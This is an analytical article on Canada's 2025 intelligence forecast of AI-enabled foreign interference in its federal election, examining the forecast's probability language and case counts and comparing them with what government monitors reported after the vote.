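# Canada's 2025 forecast of AI-enabled threats to its federal election, and what happened

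## What the 2025 report is and what it predicted

*Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process: 2025 Update* is a public forecast by the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) of how hostile actors would use artificial intelligence against Canada's next federal election. CSE, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, collects foreign communications and defends the federal government's networks. It released the forecast on 6 March 2025, and Canadians voted on 28 April. CSE thought it very likely that China, Russia and Iran would use AI-enabled tools to try to interfere, and very unlikely that any of this would fundamentally undermine the vote. After the election, the federal government reported no significant use of generative AI by hostile states. Whether that counts against the forecast depends a good deal on exactly what CSE predicted.

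### A series that turned to AI

The 2025 update is the fifth in a series. The Government of Canada Publications catalogue record for *Cyber threats to Canada's democratic process* lists issues for 2017, 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (the Cyber Centre), CSE's public-facing branch, publishes the series and still lists the 2025 update as the newest.

Earlier editions covered cyber threats to elections in general, such as attacks that flood an election authority's website with traffic, or break-ins to voter databases. The 2025 edition covers only AI. CSE said that its 2023 findings still stood and that AI had advanced fast enough to need separate treatment. Before the 2021 election, by CSE's account, known or likely China-affiliated actors spread disinformation about candidates they considered hostile to Beijing, without using AI. The same operation in 2025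 would have been interference, but it would not have confirmed a prediction about AI.

The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) based *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2025) on classified and open sources, but did not mark which judgments rely on which. Outsiders can check only the open sources. The PDF edition has just over a hundred endnotes, many of them citing news stories, academic papers and technology companies' threat reports. The cutoff for new information was 27 January 2025, three months before the vote, so the report could not cover the warning that officials gave Chrystia Freeland's Liberal leadership campaign in early February about a Chinese-sponsored disinformation campaign against her.

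Generative AI produces new content (text, images, audio, video or software code) from patterns in its training data. Predictive AI uses such patterns to classify existing data. With it, an analyst can quickly search a huge store of personal records for voters who share a particular fear. A deepfake is an image, video or audio clip that a machine learning model has made or altered. The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) distinguishes deepfakes from "cheap fakes", which are made with simpler software and are easier to spot. CSE's 2024 briefing on the series, *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process*, describes a social botnet as a cluster of fake profiles run by software that mimics real users. Canada's public inquiry into foreign interference released the briefing.

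### Seven phrases and their percentages

CSE states its judgments in seven fixed phrases, each of which stands for a range of probability: almost no chance (1–9%), very unlikely (10–24%), unlikely (25–39%), roughly even chance (40–59%), likely (60–74%), very likely (75–89%) and almost certainly (90–99%). CSE says the percentages come from logic, available information, prior judgments and unnamed "methods that increase the accuracy of estimates", not from statistical analysis. "Very likely" therefore expresses the analysts' confidence rather than a rate calculated from past elections.

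Such a table is useful because the language of uncertainty can itself cause confusion, as Ho, Budescu and colleagues warned in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015). In the 2019 edition of *Cyber threats to Canada's democratic process*, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) gave each phrase a single value, such as 20% for "very unlikely", 80% for "very likely" and 100% for "almost certainly". The 2021 edition kept those values, and the 2023 edition, the last before the 2025 report, used ranges. In 2025, CSE lists "possibly" among its qualifiers, but the chart has no entry for it.

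### The judgments on Canada

Seven judgments bear directly on Canada and its 2025 election.

| What CSE expected | Phrase | Range |
|---|---|---|
| China, Russia and Iran use AI-enabled tools to attempt to interfere before and during the election | Very likely | 75–89% |
| China-affiliated actors continue to target Chinese-diaspora communities in Canada on social media | Very likely | 75–89% |
| Threat actors target politicians and parties for hack-and-leak operations (stealing private material and publishing it) | Likely | 60–74% |
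| Cybercriminals exploit the election for scams and fraud | Likely | 60–74% |
| Hostile actors carry out a destructive cyber attack on election infrastructure, outside of imminent or direct armed conflict | Very unlikely | 10–24% |
| Sexual deepfakes of public figures keep spreading unabated unless legal and regulatory guidelines change | Very likely | 75–89% |
| Disinformation or any AI-enabled cyber activity fundamentally undermines the integrity of the democratic process | Very unlikely | 10–24% on the scale, "roughly 10-30%" in the summary |

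The predictions about diaspora communities and scams do not mention AI, so ordinary propaganda would fulfil the first and ordinary fraud the second. For hack-and-leak operations, CSE separately judged it "likely" that attackers would use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to converse with their targets as part of a long phishing operation, in which a false message tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file.

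CSE gave low odds to a destructive attack, such as one that paralysed telecommunications on election day. Canadians vote on paper in general elections, but voter registration, election websites and officials' communications are digital, and CSE regarded all three as exposed. It considered women and 2SLGBTQI+ people in public life most at risk from sexual deepfakes, and argued that the images deter their targets from taking part in politics, whether or not their creators had a political purpose.

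CSE was more confident about two other sources of disinformation than about China, Russia or Iran. It judged that domestic actors, along with activists and thrill-seekers abroad, would "almost certainly" use off-the-shelf generative AI to spread disinformation ahead of a national election. It was equally confident that Canadians would keep encountering AI-enabled disinformation meant for Americans, because the two countries share so much of their media.

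### The case against each state

China had the fullest record of targeting Canada itself. In 2023 Spamouflage, a network of fake accounts that CSE considers probably Chinese-run, spread disinformation aimed at dozens of members of Parliament, including the prime minister and the leader of the opposition. It had also used generative AI against Mandarin-speaking figures in Canada. Abroad, researchers in Taiwan had found a likely botnet of more than 14,000 accounts around the 2024 presidential election. The accounts repeated the themes of Chinese state media and attacked the candidate Lai Ching-te, and some had AI-generated profile pictures. CSE also pointed to China's mass collection of data on politicians and citizens, and thought China likely had both the ability and the intent to analyse that data with machine learning.

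CSE based its assessment of Russia on conduct in other countries, and none of its main examples was a Russian AI operation against a Canadian election. It called Russia and pro-Russian groups the most aggressive actors it could identify in elections worldwide, and thought their aim was to hurt parties and candidates they see as pro-Western. Among the networks it described, Doppelganger imitates the websites of real newspapers such as *Der Spiegel* and *The Guardian* and fills them with machine-written articles. CopyCop publishes similar articles on invented Western news sites, and Storm-1679 swamps journalists and fact-checkers with requests to verify stories, to use up their time.

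The evidence on Iran was weaker still. Its Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps broke into one US presidential campaign in 2024 by spear phishing (phishing tailored to a particular person) and tried to get into another, but CSE could not establish whether AI had played any part. The Corps had used language models to write convincing emails in other operations, and CSE inferred from this that it could do the same against election infrastructure.

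CSE thought it almost certain that Russia and Iran ranked Canada below the United States and the United Kingdom as a target. It gave no argument with the ranking, so its reasoning has to be inferred. CSE explained foreign interest in Canada largely by its alliances, its trade and its closeness to the United States, which would make Canada a less important target for a state whose main dispute is with the United States. CSE's examples fit this ranking, since the Iranian operation targeted American campaigns and the Russian ones mostly targeted American and European audiences. In 2021, CSE had already called Canada a lower-priority target than other countries and thought interference on the American scale unlikely.

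This fits a little awkwardly with the headline judgment. CSE wrote that "if these states do target Canada" they would probably choose low-effort operations, but elsewhere it put the chance of their trying at 75–89%. It also called China "likely" to use data-driven and AI-made propaganda on Canadian voters but "very likely", with the other two states, to use AI-enabled tools to attempt interference. The wordings can be reconciled, though CSE leaves that to the reader. "Attempt to interfere" covers more than propaganda, and generative AI makes a low-effort operation so cheap that even a low-priority country may be targeted. CSE had counted 102 reported cases of generative AI in elections during 2023 and 2024, and it attributed the growth to tools that were better, cheaper and easier to get.

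### Why CSE expected few people to notice

CSE judged interference very likely but serious damage very unlikely, because most foreign AI-generated content likely gains no significant visibility in democratic societies, as was true of disinformation before AI. German intelligence counted 800,000 views for the 700 fake websites of Doppelganger, a Russian campaign, between November 2023 and August 2024. That averages a little over 1,100 views per site. CSE compared the total with the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a German newspaper that typically gets more than nine million views in a month. Platforms and governments had also been taking such networks down.

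Help from inside the target country changes this. Domestic commentators have followers who trust them and are connected to one another, so a story they repeat spreads much further than one from an anonymous account, whether or not the commentators know where it came from.

CSE's main example came from the 2024 American election. That October, Storm-1516, another Russian network, released a deepfake video in which a man appeared to accuse Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, of abusing him when Walz was a high school teacher. The man seemed to be a real former student of Walz's school. CSE thought the operators had probably researched the school's students and built the fake from one man's likeness. Despite this preparation, the video drew significant attention only after influential American commentators took it up.

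The case gives the general claim only modest support, because it is one incident, which CSE's endnotes trace to a single article in *Wired*. But if reach depends on whether a popular commentator happens to pick up a story, a foreign operation can fail many times and succeed once, and nobody can predict which attempt will succeed. CSE accepted this, calling the visibility of any given piece of disinformation among Canadians unpredictable. It expected the platforms' retreat from professional fact-checking to make the problem worse.

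### How far anyone can score the forecast

In its summary, CSE misstated the probability range for the judgment that mattered most to voters. It explained "very unlikely" as "roughly 10-30% chance", but its own scale defines the term as 10–24% and gives 25–39% to "unlikely". The official French text, the Centre de la sécurité des télécommunications' *Cybermenaces contre le processus démocratique du Canada* (2025), repeats the error, so it is not a typing mistake in one version. It was not carried over from the previous edition either, since CSE also used 10–24% there.

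The difference between the two readings hardly matters for scoring, and the probability is surprisingly high on either one. At 17%, the middle of the official range, about one election in six would have its integrity fundamentally undermined. Few people would take "very unlikely" to mean that, and it is hard to believe that CSE meant it.

News outlets repeated the report's phrases but stressed different ones. Global News' *China, Russia ‘very likely’ to use AI to try and disrupt next* (2025) led with the threat, gave no percentages and called harm to the integrity of the vote "unlikely", where the report said "very unlikely". *Influence campaigns and fake porn*, a *National Post* story (Nardi, 2025), put the reassuring judgment directly under the headline. The Canadian Press' *Canadians should expect AI-enabled foreign meddling in election* (2025) put the expected meddling first and the reassurance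 two paragraphs later.

A more serious obstacle is that CSE never set resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether a predicted event has happened. An "attempt" can fail or go unseen, and CSE set no minimum size, so a handful of posts that nobody read might qualify. "AI-enabled" is also broad, because it covers predictive AI as well as generated content. One of CSE's examples is a group of Russian propaganda agencies that bought advertising from Meta, whose targeting relies on predictive AI. By that standard, nearly any paid campaign on social media is AI-enabled. And when a state uses machine learning to sift stolen data, outsiders may never find out, as CSE acknowledged when it said such use is difficult to observe. It is therefore hard to imagine what evidence could prove the judgment wrong, though a single documented case could prove it right.

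CSE didn't say what threshold would count as "fundamentally undermine" or who would decide whether events had crossed it. So anything short of an overturned result could be called less than fundamental.

CSE's statement that China, Russia and Iran "will very likely" use these tools could apply to each state separately or to all three together. If each has an 82% chance of trying, which is the middle of the range, and the three act independently, the chance that all of them try is about 55%, and the chance that at least one does is above 99%. The English text has them trying "before and during" the election, while the French text has "avant ou pendant" (before or during), which is easier to satisfy. Of the seven judgments, the one on a destructive attack is the easiest to check, because people would notice a disruption such as a telephone outage on election day.

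If someone settles the definitions anyway, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. At 82%, a "very likely" judgment scores (1 − 0.82)² = 0.03 if the event happens and 0.82² = 0.67 if it does not. One bad score would not show that CSE's analysts were poor forecasters, because events with an 82% chance fail to happen nearly one time in five. But the judgment may score 0.03 or 0.67 depending only on whether a few machine-written posts from a Russian network count as an attempt to interfere.

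## The count of AI use in 151 elections and the 2023 forecast

CSE had already predicted in December 2023 that hostile actors would use generative AI against the next Canadian election. Its 2023 update used information available up to 26 October 2023 and mostly looked two years ahead, a period that included the April 2025 vote. In 2025, CSE supported its new forecast with a count of AI use in elections around the world.

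### What CSE expected in 2023

In its 2023 update, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) judged that AI-made content about national elections would "almost certainly" increase worldwide within two years, and that botnets would "almost certainly" make more use of generative AI. CSE was less confident about Canada. It judged that foreign adversaries would "likely" use generative AI to target the next federal election, and that foreign adversaries or hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause) would "very likely" use it to influence voters before the election.

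These two judgments don't contradict each other, because adding hacktivists to the list of suspects can only raise the probability that someone on it acts. But people who saw only one judgment would get a different impression from those who saw only the other. In its news release, the Communications Security Establishment (2023) gave only the "very likely" judgment. On internal slides about the same edition, it gave only the "likely" one, with deepfakes and botnets as examples.

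CSE also thought it "very likely" that the ability to make deepfakes had surpassed the ability to detect them, and "likely" that the public would increasingly fail to notice AI-assisted influence campaigns. If CSE was right that this activity would grow and become harder to notice, a count of reported cases would miss a larger share of it each year.

### From "likely" to "very likely"

CSE's 2025 update maintained its 2023 findings but raised its likelihood rating for foreign states from "likely" to "very likely". It also named China, Russia and Iran where it had previously written "foreign adversaries".

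Naming the countries is a smaller change than it looks, because CSE had already named China and Russia in its internal slides on the 2023 edition, in a judgment about diplomatic tensions where the public text had only "a hostile state". Iran was the new addition. In 2023, CSE had written that Russia and China were the only countries reported to have actively targeted foreign elections over the previous two and a half years.

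The higher odds are hard to interpret because the predicted event also changed. The 2023 forecast was about the use of generative AI to target the election, while the 2025 forecast was about an attempt to interfere using "AI-enabled tools", CSE's wider label. A broader event is more probable even if the forecaster has learned nothing new. But the 2025 forecast also named three states, which makes the event less probable by excluding every other foreign adversary. The higher odds therefore don't by themselves show that CSE had become more worried, though its new count gave it a reason to be.

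### How CSE counted

The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) counted 151 elections in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 124 were national elections. The other 27 were the 2024 European Parliament election, which CSE counted once for each EU member state. That election makes up 18% of the total, and CSE does not explain whether it counted a campaign aimed at several member states once or several times.

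The analysts looked for hostile uses of generative AI in the 12 months before each election. They found 102 reported cases affecting 41 elections, or 27% of the 151. Because of the 12-month window, a case can count toward the year after it happened. CSE gives the example of fake bikini pictures of a Bangladeshi politician that circulated before the country's 2024 election, and cites a news story about them from December 2023.

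CSE sorted the cases into three categories. It published yearly figures for disinformation campaigns and botnets, and the yearly split for sexual deepfakes can be calculated from its percentages.

| | 2023 | 2024 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic disinformation campaigns | 7 | 53 | 60 |
| Social botnets | 3 | 33 | 36 |
| Elections with sexual deepfakes of politicians | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 10 | 92 | 102 |

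The definitions are broad. A "synthetic disinformation campaign" can be a "sporadic and uncoordinated effort", so a few fakes by unconnected people might qualify. A botnet qualifies if a language model writes its posts or if its profiles are AI-made, so AI-generated profile pictures are enough. For harassment, however, CSE counted elections rather than incidents. In June 2024, British media reported 400 altered pornographic pictures of more than 30 prominent women politicians, and together they could add only one to the total.

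The count also leaves out much of what CSE meant by "AI-enabled". CSE knew of three phishing operations against political targets in the period, aimed at the Trump and Harris campaigns and at Moldovan officials, but it could not confirm that any of them involved AI. It gave no figure for the use of machine learning to analyse stolen or purchased data. The 102 cases therefore cover fake content and fake accounts, only part of what CSE went on to predict for Canada.

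### Checking the arithmetic

Some of the Communications Security Establishment's (CSE) figures seem to conflict. The PDF edition repeats them from the web version, and its endnotes do not resolve the discrepancies because they cite examples rather than a full list of cases. CSE's communications plan for the 2023 edition called for stressing that the assessment was "data-driven", but nobody outside the agency can repeat the count without a full list.

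CSE counted 34 botnets in its summary but 36 in the body of the report. The headline total of 102 must use the larger figure, because 60 + 36 + 6 = 102. The 34 may be left over from an earlier draft. CSE also wrote in the summary that it could not attribute "the majority" of the AI-enabled campaigns, but its chart put the unattributed share at 49%. The gap is small, since 49% of 102 is 50 cases and a majority would be 52.

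The yearly percentages look worse but are probably fine. According to CSE, synthetic disinformation campaigns targeted 14% of elections in 2023, 27% in 2024, and 40 of the 151 elections across both years. Forty out of 151 is 26.5%, almost the same as the 2024 share. Even allowing for rounding, the figures fit together only if about a dozen or fewer of the elections took place in 2023. That is not believable, because the percentages in the 2023 update imply 53 national elections in 2022 alone.

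The two sets of figures probably differ because they measure different things. The percentages cover only disinformation campaigns, whereas the 40 elections are those in which someone used AI to "create or spread" disinformation, which would include botnets. Suppose that 50 of the elections were in 2023 and 101 in 2024. If disinformation campaigns targeted 7 elections in 2023 and 27 in 2024, the percentages would be 14% and 27%, and the total would be 34. Six more elections with a botnet but no disinformation campaign would bring the total to 40, and one more with only sexual deepfakes would bring it to the 41 in the summary.

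The same split reproduces CSE's percentages for botnets (3 of 50 is 6%, and 16 of 101 is 16%) and sexual deepfakes (6 of 101 is 6%). CSE did not publish the number of elections in each year, so the split is a reconstruction, but it fits every share that CSE published.

### Who was behind the cases

CSE could not credibly attribute 49% of the cases. It linked 19% to Russia or Russia-aligned actors, 17% to domestic actors, including political parties, 11% to China or China-aligned actors, 2% (about two cases) to Iran and 2% to others. Russia, China and Iran together account for 32% of all cases and 63% of those that CSE could attribute.

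These shares allow a rough check on the forecast for Canada. Thirty-two per cent of 102 is about 33 cases, which can have affected at most 33 elections, or 22% of the 151. If Canada had been a typical country, its chance of a reported case linked to any of the three states would, based on this count, have been at most about one in five, while CSE put the chance that those states would try at 75–89%.

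There are good reasons to estimate above the average. The unattributed half may include more state operations, and some attempts never come to light. Canada's alliances and its history with China also make it a more attractive target than most countries. But these are judgments about Canada and hidden activity. The dataset shows that such operations were possible and becoming more common, but it does not come close to supporting 75% on its own.

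### What the rise from 1 to 102 shows

CSE compares the 102 cases of 2023 and 2024 with a single case it had counted between 2021 and 2023. The 2023 update does not include that figure. CSE wrote instead that reported cases of synthetic election disinformation were "relatively low" compared with the amount of synthetic content online. It also described a fake video of Joe Biden as one of "thousands" of deepfakes of politicians on social media. The earlier count could be one or many, depending on what qualifies as targeting an election.

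The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) seems to have changed its counting rules between the two editions. In the endnotes to its 2023 update, CSE explained that its figures for targeted elections excluded "Online Foreign Influence Activity", but influence activity makes up most of what it counted in 2025. CSE does not say how it arrived at the single earlier case, so it is unclear whether the exclusion applied to it. The change does affect other comparisons. CSE could not attribute 85% of incidents in 2022, compared with 49% of the AI cases in 2023 and 2024, but the earlier figure covers cyber activity such as attacks on election websites, so the difference does not show that attribution became easier.

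The two periods also overlap, since both include 2023. In the later edition, CSE counted 10 cases for that year's elections alone. Timing explains some of the difference, because the 2023 update could not cover the last two months of the year. For example, CSE's 2025 endnotes include a *New York Times* article, "Is Argentina the First A.I. Election?", published on 15 November 2023, about three weeks after the earlier cutoff.

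The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) was also searching harder, or at least with more help. In a presentation to political parties before the 2023 edition came out, it called AI the biggest change from earlier editions, so its analysts had only recently begun to look for cases of AI use. By 2025 they could draw on much more outside work. Their sources on botnets include 2024 reports by OpenAI, by Taiwan's AI Labs and by researchers at Clemson University, who described a network promoting Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame.

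Comparing 2023 with 2024 within the later dataset is fairer, because CSE presumably applied the same rules to both years. Cases rose from 10 to 92, about ninefold. Part of that increase comes from the large number of elections in 2024. Almost two billion people in more than 70 countries could vote that year, according to Farooq and de Vreese in *Generative AI and disinformation in 2024 elections*.

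On the reconstruction above, disinformation campaigns rose from 7 to 53 because the number of elections, the share of elections targeted, and the number of campaigns per targeted election each about doubled, the last from one to two. The increase in elections doesn't show how readily people turned to AI. The other two increases probably do reflect more use of AI, though closer scrutiny of elections such as those in the United States and Taiwan would also raise the numbers.

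Hidden AI use could make the real increase larger than the measured one. In both editions, CSE thought its data "almost certainly" underestimated the total. Researchers on the German Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Democracy Initiative*, who counted AI incidents in six countries, called undisclosed use by campaigns a central difficulty, since political actors often have little incentive to reveal it. If detection was falling behind, as CSE predicted in 2023, the undercount would have been worse in 2024 than in 2023.

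The safest conclusion is that hostile use of generative AI in elections grew, which CSE had called almost certain. How much it grew is much less clear. The hundredfold figure is nearly meaningless, because the multiple would have fallen from 102 to 51 if CSE had found one more case from the earlier period.

### Other counts of the same elections

Independent researchers also found that AI use was widespread in 2024, but their totals differ greatly. The largest total comes from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) covers all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. IPIE found 215 incidents, with at least one in 80% of the countries.

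That is far above CSE's 27% for disinformation campaigns in the same year, largely because the panel counted a broader range of political uses. IPIE (2025) explained in a press release that its researchers used media reports worldwide to record every reported political use of generative AI, including in parties' own campaigns. They could not identify the source of 46% of incidents, close to CSE's 49%. But they traced 25% to candidates and parties and only 20% to foreign actors, while CSE linked 17% to domestic actors and 32% to Russia, China and Iran. A count limited to hostile acts leaves out most ordinary campaigning, so foreign states make up a larger share of it.

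An earlier count by researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI, was much lower. They found AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections, or 17%, according to King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations*. They counted before the British election of July 2024 and included elections that had not yet happened, so the number with interference could only go up.

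Not all of this activity was deceptive. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in *Wired* magazine's database for the 2024 elections and saw no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. One American candidate with laryngitis, for instance, openly used a cloned voice to talk to voters. *The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026) combined two such tracking projects and found uses ranging from informing and campaigning to defaming and impersonating people.

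Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated that none of the 39 deceptive cases would have cost more than a few hundred dollars without AI. They argued that generative AI makes false content cheaper to produce but no cheaper to distribute, and that people mostly accept falsehoods that fit what they already believe. As far as they knew, AI misinformation had had much less effect than people feared in every country that had voted in 2024. They acknowledged that their argument about demand for misinformation may apply best to polarised countries with close races, where parties already reach most voters.

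Stockwell came to a similar view in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* in January 2025. The institute's researchers found "no conclusive evidence" that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected any result in 2024. There was little such material compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and its audience often agreed with it already. IPIE was more alarmed about misuse. The reports it used described AI's role as harmful in 69% of the incidents in its database, but IPIE accepted that AI's effect on a particular election remains difficult to measure.

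These findings support CSE's view that most foreign AI content gets little attention, though a lack of conclusive evidence of an effect does not prove there was none. They also show a kind of harm that a count of hostile campaigns would miss. Stockwell reported that some voters could no longer tell whether election material was authentic. In the British election, a real candidate received online abuse after a profile picture that looked AI-edited led people to decide the candidacy was fake.

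## What government monitoring found during and after the election

Federal officials watched the 2025 campaign for hostile uses of AI and reported nothing significant. They found Chinese and Russian operations, but these mostly relied on methods older than generative AI. CSE wrote the forecast and helped with the monitoring, so it was partly checking its own forecast.

### The task force and the Panel

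The Security and Intelligence Threats to Elections (SITE) Task Force collects and analyses intelligence on threats to federal elections. In 2025 its four members were CSE, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the foreign ministry, and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), which chaired it. The foreign ministry's Rapid Response Mechanism, a small team of data analysts, looks for foreign information campaigns online.

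The task force briefs the Panel, which decides how the government should respond. The Panel's five members were the Clerk of the Privy Council (the head of the public service), the prime minister's national security and intelligence adviser, and the deputy ministers of justice, public safety and foreign affairs. The Government of Canada's *Cabinet Directive on the Critical Election Incident Public Protocol* allowed them to make a public announcement only if one or more incidents threatened Canada's ability to have a free and fair election. They had to decide by consensus, and they weighed the harm to the election and its credibility against their confidence in the intelligence. They did not need to know who was responsible. An AI-made fake would have had to meet the same test as any other incident.

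The Panel made no such announcement in 2025. But officials held five weekly media briefings between 24 March and 21 April, the first in a federal general election, because earlier reviewers had urged the government to tell Canadians more. At these briefings, officials could discuss incidents below the threshold. The task force monitored the election from 24 March, the day after the election call, to 5 May, a week after the vote. It sent the Panel 31 situation reports, and the Panel met eight times.

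The task force also wrote its first public after-action report on a general election. The report is an annex to the Privy Council Office's *Retrospective Report on the 45th General Election*, in which the Panel explains its decisions. The annex dates from June 2025, according to a footnote in the office's PDF edition, but the Government of Canada (2025) did not release the two reports until 2 October.

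### The finding on AI

Before the vote, the task force thought it "highly likely" that China would use AI-enabled tools to try to interfere, but only "possible" that Russia would keep using its online networks against Canadians. The public report has sections on China, Russia, India and Pakistan but none on Iran. CSE had used "very likely" for all three states it named. Its forecast covered hacking as well as propaganda, which may explain part of the difference, but neither body gave a reason.

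After the vote, the task force said it had not observed any "significant use of generative AI by hostile state actors". According to the report published by the Privy Council Office, those actors used methods "broadly similar to previous elections". Most foreign disinformation, whether AI-generated or not, gained no significant traction or visibility among the general Canadian public.

That last statement implies that some foreign AI-generated content existed, though the task force gave no examples and did not say whether states had made any of it. In February 2026, David Morrison, the deputy minister of foreign affairs and a member of the Panel, told members of Parliament more bluntly that officials "looked for it and expected it, but did not see it", according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs' *Evidence, Number 019* (2026). He was answering a question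 about deepfakes and AI labels, so the task force's written finding is safer to rely on.

The task force's finding is narrower than the forecast, which covered predictive as well as generative AI. The finding covers only "significant" use of generative AI, and the task force did not define "significant". Both the forecast and the finding could be correct if, for example, a Chinese operative had used a chatbot to draft a few posts.

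Still, it matters that officials expected to find AI and did not. Suppose the chance of state use was 82% beforehand, the middle of CSE's range. If the monitors had a 50% chance of missing such use or dismissing it as insignificant, their finding lowers the probability to about 69%. If that chance was 20%, the probability falls to about 48%, and if it was 90%, the probability barely changes, falling to about 80%. The task force did not say how it tested content for AI, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closest. However, CSE judged in 2023 that deepfakes had probably outpaced the means of detecting them, which suggests that the higher figures are more realistic.

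### The three operations

The largest operation that officials described took place on WeChat, a Chinese messaging and social media platform with more than a million users in Canada. Canadian intelligence links the platform's most popular news account, Youli-Youmian, to the Chinese Communist Party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission. The account published articles about Mark Carney, the Liberal leader and prime minister. The task force saw spikes of apparently coordinated activity on 10 March, before the election call, and on 25 March, when 30 smaller accounts boosted the articles. According to the Privy Council Office's report, users interacted with the articles 85,000 to 130,000 times, and officials estimated one to three million views. The task force could not confirm how many came from Canada.

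Government monitors reported no AI in this operation, so their published findings don't show that the 30 accounts were a social botnet as CSE defines the term. Youli-Youmian had also targeted the Conservative member of Parliament Michael Chong in 2023 and Chrystia Freeland in early 2025, which fits the view that methods had changed little.

The viewing figures are hard to reconcile with the task force's claim that foreign content went largely unseen. Nathalie Drouin, the prime minister's national security adviser and a Panel member, agreed before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs that many Chinese Canadians had likely come across the posts, and that the posts drew more engagement than Chinese state outlets such as the *People's Daily*. The task force's claim was about the "broad" public, so it could be true even if China reached much of the community it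 was targeting. The task force called the interference it had seen "small scale" overall, a phrase Global News used in its headline, *Canada's election saw 'small scale' foreign interference attempts*.

Joe Tay, the Conservative candidate in the Toronto electoral district of Don Valley North, faced transnational repression, in which a state tries to intimidate or silence its critics abroad. Tay is a Hong Kong democracy activist. In December 2024, Hong Kong police issued a warrant for his arrest and offered a bounty of HK$1 million, or about C$185,000. During the campaign, the task force saw coordinated, inauthentic accounts spreading posts about the bounty and Tay's competence for office. Intelligence connected one of the accounts to the Chinese authorities. On some Chinese platforms, a search for Tay's name in Chinese characters returned only information about the bounty and warrant.

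Officials reported no use of AI here either. The operators did not need it, because a list of blocked words is enough to filter search results, and people or simple scripts can repost a warrant.

Saliou Babou, who runs the Rapid Response Mechanism, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs that total views, likes and shares were in the thousands to tens of thousands (*Evidence, Number 021*, 2026). But audience size is a poor measure of an operation meant to frighten one person. At the same hearing, an RCMP official confirmed that officers had visited Tay's home early in the campaign and that the force had opened a criminal investigation. Michael Cooper, a Conservative member, said the police had later told Tay that it was unsafe to canvass door to door, but the RCMP official could not say when.

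Only the Russian operation had a reported link to AI, and it was indirect. A network of websites republished election items, mostly about Carney, from Russian state-controlled media. The sites got very few views, and the task force thought it unlikely that Canadians had seen them. After the Panel heard about the network, officials used the briefing on 7 April to warn the public about "large language model grooming", which means filling the web with slanted material so that chatbots, which learn from web pages and search them, will repeat it. The officials did not name the network because they did not want to draw readers to it.

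If grooming was the aim, the operation could have succeeded without human readers, because chatbots could pass its claims on to people who never visited the sites. But the task force did not say that this was the network's aim, and it reported no test of whether any chatbot had picked up the material. Even a confirmed case would not clearly fit CSE's forecast, because the operators would be trying to influence other people's AI and might not be using AI themselves.

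### Cyber security and the running of the vote

CSE's Cyber Centre monitored the systems of Elections Canada, the agency that runs federal elections, and CSIS checked its own intelligence for signs of an attack. Neither observed a significant cyber incident related to the election. This supports CSE's forecast that a destructive attack was unlikely, and it is stronger evidence than the finding on AI because a paralysed network is hard to miss. It is weaker evidence about hack-and-leak operations, since a party may not notice that its emails were stolen and the thief may wait to release them.

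Stéphane Perrault, the Chief Electoral Officer, reached a similar view about how the vote was run. RED FM's *Elections Canada says misinformation had no impact on 45th general election* (2025) reports that in September 2025 his agency said neither it nor the task force had found foreign interference, a cyber incident or a coordinated disinformation campaign affecting the administration of the election. The headline goes further than this finding. Administration means registering voters, running polls and counting ballots, and a false story can change how someone votes without affecting any of these tasks. Perrault told members of Parliament much the same on 26 November 2026, in remarks included in Elections Canada's *Statements and Speeches* (2026), but added that many false or misleading narratives had circulated.

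### What officials did not publish

The public has seen only part of the evidence. Members of the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians can read a classified version of the after-action report. Vanessa Lloyd of CSIS, who had chaired the task force, repeatedly declined to tell the House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs how many ridings foreign states had targeted, citing privacy, national security and the need to protect investigations.

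When Cooper asked which states had interfered, Lloyd named China and Russia and added that officials had monitored India and Pakistan. Lloyd did not mention Iran. Officials may have seen nothing notable from Iran, but the public report has no section on the country and so cannot confirm this.

Babou told the same hearing that officials detect many incidents they do not report, partly because they don't want to spread content that has not reached Canadians. An AI-made fake that hardly anyone had seen is the kind of incident they would leave unreported, so the public finding is better evidence about large AI operations than about small ones.

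Attribution is another difficulty. The task force warned that it can take a long time and thought public attention to interference had probably led hostile actors to hide their work better. Morrison acknowledged a similar problem with foreign diplomats. Officials had warned them not to meddle and afterwards had little misconduct to report. Morrison said that either the diplomats had listened or they "got more clever" and officials did not find out. CSE could not credibly attribute about half the AI cases in its worldwide count. If officials saw a fake in Canada but could not trace it, they would not count it as use by a hostile state.

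### Can officials judge their own work?

The Panel reviewed its own decisions, and CSE helped report on an election for which it had made a forecast. In *Reports on foreign interference in Canada’s 2025 election raise concerns*, the Canadian advocacy group Probe International questioned the independence of both the Panel and the task force. The group also wrongly claimed that officials issued no public warnings during the election. The Panel made no formal announcement, but officials described the WeChat operation on 7 April and the campaign against Tay on 21 April.

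Probe International also noted that in 2024 the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which reviews the work of the security services, had found the Panel "not adequately designed" for its purpose. The agency thought the Panel had concentrated on online disinformation and neglected more traditional interference. This criticism is serious, but it gives little reason to think the Panel would overlook AI-generated content.

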